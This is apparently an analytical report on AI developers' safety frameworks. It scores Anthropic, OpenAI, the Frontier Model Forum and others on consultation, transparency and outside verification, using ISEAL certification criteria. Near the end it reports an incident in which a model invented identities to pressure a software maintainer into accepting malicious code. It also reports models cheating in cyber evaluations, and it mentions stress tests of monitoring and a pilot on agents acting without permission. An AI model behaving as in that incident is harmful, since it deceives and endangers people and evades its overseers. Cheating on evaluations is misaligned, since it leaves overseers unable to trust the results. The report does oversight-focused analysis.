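| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the current security standard must stop | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the implied promise to pause, and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Mixed |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for AI that automates AI research | Mostly wording |
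| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and gave it approval of the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, cut the number of staff who must see full risk reports, and required disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

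In version 2.2, Anthropic loosened its security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. It argued that the main biological danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. That may be right, but an outside security specialist might have wanted to question it before the change took effect.

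Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a complete rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves some of the most demanding safeguards into the second group. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might be unable to meet the highest levels of the old policy alone. The new policy itself adds that if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace.

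Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is the most useful outside account of the rewrite. They were most worried about the loss of the pause commitment, although a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They also note that protection against theft by hostile states became only a recommendation. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised to try to match a competitor's better ones where the cost was comparable, and began reporting on models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it.

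Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could do the work of one of its entry-level researchers. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. The new policy, which came two weeks later, dropped this threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

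Anthropic had reasons for removing the rule that were not self-serving. It had found its thresholds more ambiguous than expected, it had already published a risk report on Opus 4.6, and its new reports cover some of the same ground. But a company that removes a rule just as the rule is about to apply to it needs to convince outsiders, and clause 6.5 would have required Anthropic to show them the draft first.

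### What readers noticed

A consultation might have caught an ambiguity that Anthropic fixed in its next revision. In version 3.0, Anthropic defined its remaining research threshold as AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, 37 days later, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

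The difference is large. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, so that together they provide a 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement. At double the rate, one year brings as much progress as two normal years, or

9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Researchers who become twice as productive will not necessarily achieve that, since they may still have to wait for chips or experiments. Two readers could therefore have disagreed about whether the same model had crossed the threshold. A month of comments on a draft would probably have revealed the ambiguity before the rule took effect.

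Anthropic scores one point on C3 because it reported what these readers had noticed and how it responded. They also asked whether the company could still pause when the policy did not require it to, and the new text states that it can. Both comments were requests for clarification, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats people who think the policy is wrong.

Williams and Freund proposed, for example, that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Anthropic's changelog mentions neither proposal. Anthropic's staff may well have considered both and rejected them for good reasons, but if the proposals had been formal comments under the ISEAL code, clause 6.7 would have entitled Williams and Freund to see those reasons.

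### The case for deciding internally

Anthropic does not explain in the policy or the announcement of version 3.0 why it decides on changes without public consultation. It describes the policy as a living document that it will revise as it learns more. The Forum emphasises its members' technical and operational expertise. These statements suggest two arguments against public consultation, that it is too slow and that few outsiders know enough to help.

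Speed is the stronger argument against a 60-day consultation. The gaps between the five versions from 3.0 to 3.4 were 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. A 60-day consultation on each version would have lasted longer than any of these gaps, so Anthropic would have been asking for comments on a text it already wanted to replace.

The ISEAL Code's exception for wording changes (6.11) would have covered most of version 3.1, and Anthropic could have collected the less urgent changes into one revision. The exception for urgent changes (6.12) would not have covered the February rewrite, because Anthropic based it on two and a half years of experience with the old policy. A 30-day consultation round would have delayed the rewrite until late March.

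The argument from expertise has some force for technical details, such as how to test a model's knowledge of virology. It is less convincing on whether a company should continue when it cannot make its models safe enough by its own standards. Confidentiality is not much of an obstacle, because Anthropic publishes the final policy, and a draft need not reveal more than the final version does.

Anthropic does not object in principle to outsiders judging its work. In version 3.4, it argues that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must defend the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. Those third parties would be applying the rules. A company could also let outsiders comment on the rules themselves, which would be much easier to arrange.

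### The European alternative

The European Union consulted much more widely on the same subject. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. One chapter covers safety and security, including the kind of framework that Anthropic and others had written for themselves. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere.

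The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each before the final text appeared on 10 July 2025. That made three rounds of comment, one more than ISEAL's minimum for a new standard. But participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, far less than ISEAL suggests. A large company with a policy department can answer in two weeks more easily than a small charity.

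Publishing drafts also let an outsider work out what compliance might look like before the rules were final. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the third draft of the European code to write an example safety framework for a hypothetical developer. It later produced a new version based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. Writing an example from a draft is close to the feasibility test in clause 6.8, and nobody could have done it with an unpublished draft of Anthropic's policy.

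The wide consultation left open who had the most influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the AI companies had privileged access, including their own workshops with the people leading the drafting. Such meetings make practical sense, since the companies know what they can implement. But the companies had the strongest interest in weaker rules, and the hundreds of other participants could not easily see what the separate discussions had changed.

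The process took a little over nine months and finished about ten weeks after its deadline of 2 May 2025. Anthropic later went through five versions of its own policy in half as long as the process took. Taking part did not bind anyone to the result, and Meta refused to sign the finished code.

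## What do the Forum and the developers make public?

People who had no say in a rule can still judge it if they can read the text, see the results and complain. The Frontier Model Forum scores 3 of the 12 points on the four transparency criteria, Anthropic scores 8, and the Responsible Jewellery Council scored 10. Anthropic publishes a good deal about its models, but California law now requires much of it.

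OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no scores because their current frameworks, model reports and complaints routes have not yet been checked. The last column of the table instead shows scores for a hypothetical large developer that does only what the California law SB 53 requires. Any of the four that obeys the law should score at least as high.

| Criterion | The Forum | Anthropic | A developer that does the legal minimum |
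|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Standards, procedures and change logs | 1: free, dated guidance, but no revision procedure or change log | 2 (L): current and past policies, a changelog and a procedure for changes, but no drafts | 2 (L): the framework, with reasons for any material change |
| T2 Governance and income | 2: legal form, scope and income, but no up-to-date list of directors | 3: owner, scope, decision-makers and source of funds | 1 (L): an account of internal governance |
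| T3 Assessment results | 0 (N): no assessments of its members | 3 (L): methods and results, including for models it uses only internally | 2 (L): summaries of results for released models |
| T4 Complaints and outcomes | 0: a general email address | 0: no sign of a complaints procedure for outsiders | 0: a way to contact the company |
| **Total** | **3 of 12** | **8 of 12** | **5 of 12** |

Leaving out the two criteria marked L lowers Anthropic's share from 67% to 50%. This is a little harsh on Anthropic, which first published a framework in September 2023, more than two years before the law took effect. Leaving out T3, which covers a function the Forum never claimed, raises the Forum's share from 25% to 33%.

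### Versions and change logs

The Frontier Model Forum lists its briefs and reports by date, and anyone can read them for free. But it publishes no procedure for revising them and no record of changes. In March 2025 it issued guidance on reporting biological tests and noted that regular reviews would help keep the guidance effective. At the end of July 2026 the list still showed only the original version, so a reader could not tell whether anyone had reviewed it.

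The Forum's annual report also gives two of the briefs slightly different titles from those on the list. This is probably loose naming, but without a change log readers can't easily check.

Anthropic does much better. Outsiders could see from its changelog, for example, that version 3.4 of its policy cut the number of staff who must read full risk reports. It loses a point only because the ISEAL Code requires drafts to be published (6.20) and Anthropic does not publish them. It already lost points for this under consultation, so a more lenient scorer could give it a 3 here.

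The other developers have also revised their frameworks. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's had reached version 3.1 by October 2026. A full score for either company would depend on how easily a reader can find the older versions and see what changed.

### Who pays for the Forum?

The Forum's website attributes its funding to members' fees but does not give each company's share. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the website Siviq reproduces, does not give the shares either, but it offers some clues. The Forum received $2,000,000 in membership dues and $1,096 from everything else. It had four members for most of that year, and

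$2,000,000 / 4 = $500,000.

At the end of the year, the Forum was waiting for payments of exactly $500,000. The following year it had six members and revenue of $3 million, or $500,000 per member. A flat fee of $500,000 would explain these figures. This is only an inference, since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 and may have paid on different terms.

If the fee is flat, no member can buy more influence than another. Each voting member also appoints one director, according to the return. But with a flat fee, each member would provide a sixth of the Forum's income, so the Forum would have a financial reason not to offend any of them. The fee is trivial for companies of this size.

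Clause 2.10 requires only a summary of income sources, which the Forum provides. The Forum loses a point on T2 because its latest public list of directors is a year old and its current membership is unclear, although Rijo found six companies listed as recently as October. A single current page naming its members and directors would raise the score to 3.

The return also records that the Forum had a conflict-of-interest policy but no whistleblower policy, and that no independent accountant had audited its accounts. The Forum had only one employee that year, and it may since have adopted a whistleblower policy and had its accounts audited. Clause 2.2 of the ISEAL Code requires a whistleblower policy, though none of the twelve criteria covers this requirement.

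Anthropic easily earns its 3 on T2 because its policy identifies who proposes and approves changes, and the company pays for its own framework. Clause 2.10 is more useful for an industry body, whose backers may be less obvious.

### What a system card reveals

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model that describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, which assess the dangers from its models more generally. Both kinds of document normally contain much more than clause 7.23 of the ISEAL Code requires, which can be as little as the word "certified" for each client.

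When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it classed the reasoning version as having High capability in biology. It also reported that it and its partners, including the British and American government testing institutes, had spent 5,000 hours trying to make the model misbehave. Anthropic disclosed that it had become hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's old research threshold. By contrast, a shopper could not learn from a shrimp farm's certificate that the farm had only just passed.

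However, these findings, such as "high capability in biology", describe the model, while a certificate covers the client's conduct. To learn whether a developer followed its own framework, a reader would need to know whether it ran every required test on time, whether the promised safeguards were in place at release, and who approved any exception. Failures on these points are the nearest equivalent to non-conformities. The ISEAL Code does not require a scheme to publish non-conformities, so Anthropic can get full marks on T3 without publishing a list of its lapses.

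Because Anthropic now has to disclose redactions in its risk reports, a reader can at least see where something is missing.

The legal minimum scores only 2 because SB 53 doesn't require a public report until a developer releases a new model, and a company's most capable model may be one that only its own staff use. Under SB 53, the developer sends the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, but the state does not have to publish them.

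### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) is a broader measure that covers all five developers. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM came first with 95. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI tied for last with 14.

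The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had revised the indicators and some of the companies were new. The ranking of topics is more informative. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. The twelve criteria cover none of these, which is the main reason Anthropic scores 67% on the criteria and 46% on the index.

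IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence of what a frontier developer could safely disclose, because IBM does not build the most capable models and has less to protect from attackers and competitors.

### Two American laws

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, whose amended version became law on 27 March 2026, uses the same two tests. The European Union's computing threshold for extra duties is a tenth as high. Rijo reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above the European threshold by June 2025, and that far fewer are above the American one.

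| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main publications | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

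T1 and T3 are marked L because of SB 53. The law requires a large developer to review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Because publication comes after the decision, the requirement does not give outsiders a chance to comment on a draft. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January, so no score is based on it.

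A company can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The trade secret exception is the widest because it lets a company withhold details that would help a competitor, even if they would not help an attacker.

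SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. This makes a published framework more valuable to readers, but gives the company a reason to promise less or write more vaguely. The penalty is small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, and the largest developers earn far more than that.

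The law has probably improved reporting where voluntary practice was weakest. In November 2025, shortly before the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI now has to report such incidents whether or not it has a voluntary policy.

The Frontier Model Forum is wary of broad reporting rules. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that vague definitions would bury important reports under trivial ones, and that short deadlines could produce unreliable accounts. The Forum wants the companies that must report to help define what counts as an incident. Its worry about trivial reports is reasonable, but its objection to short deadlines is weaker. A company can send a brief first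 notice and correct it later, and a government that hears of an attack only after a thorough analysis may be too late to help.

### The case for secrecy

A detailed report on a biological test could help an attacker, which the Forum calls an information hazard. It could also give the idea of using AI to someone who had never considered it, which the Forum calls an attention hazard.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore divides the contents of a test report into three tiers.

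| Tier | Who should see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, an outline of the method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| 2 | Trusted experts, government agencies and other developers | Detailed threat scenarios, full methods, detailed results and the techniques testers used to make the model more capable |
| 3 | The developer and others who need the information to manage the risk | Exploitable weaknesses, training data and private test questions |

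The guidance sorts 18 kinds of information in this way, but for eight of them the tier may depend on what the test finds. If a model crosses a danger threshold, for example, the developer might publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim and there should be less to hide.

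This is sensible, but it means reports may give much less detail about alarming results than about reassuring ones. A report could be short because the model is dangerous, the test was careless or the company is secretive, and a reader may be unable to tell which.

Experts also disagreed about whether to publish the techniques that testers use to get the best performance out of a model, such as extra training or giving it tools. Many wanted to, but there was not enough agreement to put the techniques in Tier 1. The techniques matter because testers who put in little effort will underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. The Forum suggests publishing the number of hours testers spent but not the details of what they did, which is a useful compromise.

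Some of the secrecy is for commercial reasons. The Forum gives proprietary concerns as one reason for keeping training data private, and puts some in-house tests in Tier 2 on similar grounds. Companies are entitled to trade secrets, but protecting them is a separate purpose from preventing bioterrorism.

### Dangerous or merely awkward?

We can use the Forum's tiers to test the argument for secrecy against the disclosures in the ISEAL Code. The judgements in this table are about a typical case.

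| Disclosure | Could it help an attacker? | Why a developer might dislike it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model crossed a threshold (7.23) | Seldom | It may worry customers and governments |
| The nature of non-conformities (7.23, recommended only) | Yes, if it reveals a weakness that nobody has fixed | It shows that the company broke its own rules |
| Comments on a draft, with responses (6.7) | Rarely, and the company can redact them | Good objections stay on the public record |
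| A public change log (stricter than 4.4) | Hardly ever | Readers can see when a promise becomes weaker |
| Sources of income (2.10) | No | It shows whom the organisation depends on |
| Summaries of concluded complaints (3.6) | Yes, if one describes a working jailbreak | It draws attention to failures |

Only two of the six pose a serious danger, and a company can deal with both by removing technical details or delaying publication until it has fixed the problem. Under the Forum's own tiers, high-level findings and overall risk levels are public, except findings that would confirm a specific new threat. A developer that follows these tiers will normally disclose more than clause 7.23 requires, so it can seldom cite biological risk as a reason to publish less than that.

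The Forum and ISEAL treat fixed problems differently. ISEAL lets a scheme keep a non-conformity private if the client deals with it before the certification decision. The Forum suggests that companies can share information about a model's weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The Forum's approach is better for AI because a repaired weakness is much less useful to attackers, and other developers may have the same one.

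### What the members tell each other

The Forum's members share with each other some of what they withhold from the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement they signed in March 2025. Under it, only member companies exchange information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, about attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and about worrying capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks.

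The case for keeping this private is strong. If OpenAI discovers a jailbreak that also works on Google's models, Google needs the exact wording but the public does not. Companies will also share less if a regulator or competitor can use the information against them. The agreement limits recipients to nine safety and security uses, such as testing models and improving safeguards. The Forum has also had to ensure that the exchanges comply with competition law, which restricts what rivals can tell each other.

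It is harder to find out whether the agreement works. The Future of Life Institute noted in November 2025 that details of its implementation and use were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement, it said, to develop material on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May the Forum published the list of permitted uses and claimed "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gave no examples or figures.

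The Forum could safely report once a year how many warnings members had exchanged on each subject, how many had led to a fix, and how long the fixes took. With only six members, a very detailed breakdown might reveal which company had a problem, but yearly totals would reveal little about any one company. The totals would still show whether members use the agreement every week or have hardly used it since the first announcement.

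The Forum's mandate also covers governments and civil society. It plans to try sharing with other frontier developers first and is exploring what it could share with governments. Until it shares with other developers, those outside the Forum could remain exposed to a jailbreak that all six members have already fixed.

### Where an outsider can complain

A virologist might think that a developer's biology test was far too easy and that the company should not have released the model. Under the ISEAL Code, the virologist could use a documented complaints procedure, get a decision within a set time and later read a public summary of the outcome (3.5, 3.6).

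The Frontier Model Forum's *Contact us* gives a general email address for information and partnerships. Someone may well read and answer a complaint sent there, but the Forum does not say who would consider it or by when, and it publishes no outcomes. The email address for comments on its jailbreak scale is only for that document. The score of 0 has no N because a complaint could concern the Forum's own guidance or its decision to admit a member.

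Anthropic's score of 0 is provisional, since a suitable procedure could exist among its other policies. A channel for staff to report breaches would not count, because outsiders, such as a virologist at a university, could not use it. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers and forbids retaliation against them. Such channels are useful because employees know things that outsiders cannot.

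SB 53 does give outsiders one way to raise concerns, by requiring California's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The definition of an incident is narrow and centres on actual or imminent serious harm, so the virologist's complaint about an easy test would probably not qualify. From 2027 the office must also publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies, so readers will not be able to tell which developer had the most incidents.

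## Who verifies that developers follow their frameworks?

A system card or risk report is a company's own account of its models, so its value depends partly on whether anyone else has checked it. Outside experts now test many frontier models, but they much less often check whether the company followed its own rules, as an auditor in an ISEAL scheme would. On the four verification criteria, Anthropic scores 6 out of 12 points and OpenAI 4, while the Responsible Jewellery Council scored 12.

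The scores for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are provisional because they rest mainly on the frameworks those companies published in 2025 and on one pilot study. The Forum never claimed to verify what its members do, so all its zeros are marked N.

| Body | V1 Auditable requirements | V2 Independent assessment and decision | V3 Oversight of assessors | V4 Consequences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
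| The Forum | 0 (N): no requirements for members | 0 (N): no assessments | 0 (N): no assessors to oversee | 0 (N): no penalty for ignoring its guidance | **0** |
| Anthropic | 1: published thresholds, but room to disagree about whether a model has crossed one | 2: outside evaluators and criteria for their independence, but the company decides | 2: repeated outside reviews of its risk reports, on terms the company sets | 1: disclosed a long gap in a safeguard, but no sign of a deadline or outside check | **6** |
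| OpenAI | 1: detailed thresholds with elastic wording | 1: frequent outside tests, but no sign of rules on testers' conflicts of interest | 1: outside reviews of single parts of its work | 1: repairs that no outsider has verified | **4** |
| Google DeepMind | 1: elastic wording | 1: took part in an outside pilot assessment | 0: no sign of any | 1 (L): a possible fine | **3** |
| Meta | 1: elastic wording | 1: took part in the same pilot | 0: no sign of any | 1 (L): a possible fine | **3** |
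| xAI | 2: numerical limits, but on a narrow subject | 0: absent from the pilot, and no sign of another assessment | 0: no sign of any | 1 (L): a possible fine | **3** |

The three points marked L exist only because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

### Testing a model or checking a company

An outside laboratory can test how well a model answers biology questions, but someone has to read the company's records and talk to its staff to find out whether the company kept the promises in its framework.

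Outside work on frontier AI answers several different questions:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The British government's test of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network |
| Do the safeguards work? | Three weeks of attempts to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents |
| Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
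| Did the company do everything its framework requires? | No sign of a published example at any of the five developers |

The non-profit METR has done much of this verification. According to METR's *Updates*, it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, stress-tested the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, and evaluated new models from both companies before release. None of these was a review of a company's compliance with its whole framework.

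An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, committed the company to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. There is no sign that Anthropic published the results of such a review.

### Would two auditors agree?

An auditor can only check a rule if its meaning is reasonably definite. This table lists one threshold or limit from each developer's framework. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Meta's from its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), and xAI's from its *Risk Management Framework* (2025).

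| Developer | Threshold or limit | What two auditors might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research moves at about twice its earlier rate | How to measure progress, and how much of the speed-up AI caused |
| OpenAI | A model can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided | How many is "many", and what counts as hardened |
| Google DeepMind | AI development accelerates "substantially" from historical rates | Whether a given acceleration is substantial |
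| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Whether an attacker could have managed another way |
| xAI | A model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Very little, once they agree on the questions |

xAI does best here. Two people who put the same questions to the same model would get nearly the same figure. But the company's 2025 framework also set a limit on dishonesty of less than one in two on a public test, so two auditors could readily agree that a model that lied 49% of the time had passed. Clause 6.16 of the ISEAL Code rewards a clear limit even if it is a lax one. xAI loses a point because its figure measures how often a model refuses chosen questions, which may reveal little about how dangerous the model would be without those refusals.

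OpenAI's threshold is harder to apply. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

Two outside tests are relevant to this question. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's UK AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute says the results suggest a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*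 (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The security company Irregular used real software and hardware for some of its challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges graded Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none graded Elite.

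One auditor could cite the simulated network under the second part of OpenAI's definition, while another could object under the first part that a simulation is not a real critical system, and point to the unsolved Elite challenges. The ambiguity did little harm this time because OpenAI was cautious and did not rule out the Critical level. It would do more harm if a company that wanted to release a model quickly picked the reading that suited it.

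### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for automated research received a more thorough outside review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the company's models are improving and how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

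The answer depends a good deal on the method:

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same estimate under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This matters if a threshold counts only the part that AI causes. The simplest way to separate that part is to take 80% of the increase:

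1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the 95% range and 2.44 at the top. Two competent auditors with the same data could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

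METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came closer to auditing the company than any test of a model could, because readers of the public report could hardly have discovered how close Anthropic's own estimate was to that threshold.

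METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said the conclusion rested on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. The outside review may have influenced the decision, although Anthropic could have been about to make it anyway. The filing did not settle whether the July models had crossed the early warning threshold.

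### Who assesses and who decides

In a normal ISEAL scheme, the auditor does not work for the company it audits, and someone other than the auditor decides whether to grant the certificate. AI developers' own staff do most of the assessment, and their senior managers can decide to release a model even if an outside evaluator advises against it.

Anthropic has gone furthest towards independent assessment. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In the same update, Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise in how tests of AI can go wrong, and that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it.

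The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has been a business partner of Anthropic since December 2025 and trains its consultants to use Anthropic's models. Readers may reasonably ask how Anthropic applied its independence rule to Accenture.

There is less evidence of outside verification for Google and Meta, but both took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission. According to METR, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except in the cases noted in the report. Four competitors were therefore able to give the same outside organisation confidential information about the same risk.

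The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a December 2025 research agreement with Google DeepMind, which expanded an earlier collaboration. Joint research is useful, but a research partner has a different job from an auditor.

### Who checks the assessors?

When a scheme owner audits with its own staff, the ISEAL Code requires an outsider to oversee them (7.19, 7.20). A developer's safety staff are in the same position as those auditors, so an outsider who reviews their risk reports does part of the overseer's job. Anthropic gets 2 points for V3 because of this kind of outside review.

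The reviews have been substantive. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. This criticism suggests that METR was not just trying to please the company.

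But Anthropic controls how much the reviewers can tell the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains the terms of that review, which differed from those of the longer assessment.

| | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Acceleration assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, the private risk report and staff |
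| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic did | Redacted nothing, but its comments led to minor changes | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had more access in the second case, but its readers could see less of what it relied on. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, especially for anyone who worries about a race, but a company would also want to remove such information for commercial reasons. METR had the right to reveal that material had been redacted and whether the redactions mattered. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was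 all METR had relied on.

Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. The company could decline individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. An auditor would be suspicious if a shrimp farmer closed off a pond halfway through a visit, though an AI developer may have better reasons for secrecy.

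Payment is less of a problem than in Karachi or Gujarat. METR gets most of its funding from donations, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a large amount of free access to the developers' models. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

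METR still depends on the companies for access, and it acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access in future. Auditors in Gujarat risked losing a fee if they reported high pollution, and an AI evaluator that reports high risk may similarly not be invited back, even if it isn't seeking payment.

Nobody seems to check METR the way accreditation bodies check certification companies, although there are plans to certify AI auditors. Some of its work would be harder to repeat than a smoke measurement, because a second team would need the same confidential data. The British institute would be a slightly awkward choice for this role because it is one of METR's funders.

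During one of the institute's own routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, invented identities to pressure a maintainer of real software into accepting malicious code. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated it and later described changes to its security. It has also reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations. This openness is to its credit, but the public learned about the incident from the organisation responsible for the test.

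Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to developers. Cotra works at METR, so this would mean closer scrutiny of Cotra's own employer. By the same reasoning, the November redactions inconvenienced readers and also made it harder to judge METR.

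Cotra's more basic objection is that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators would do more good by producing new evidence than by checking claims.

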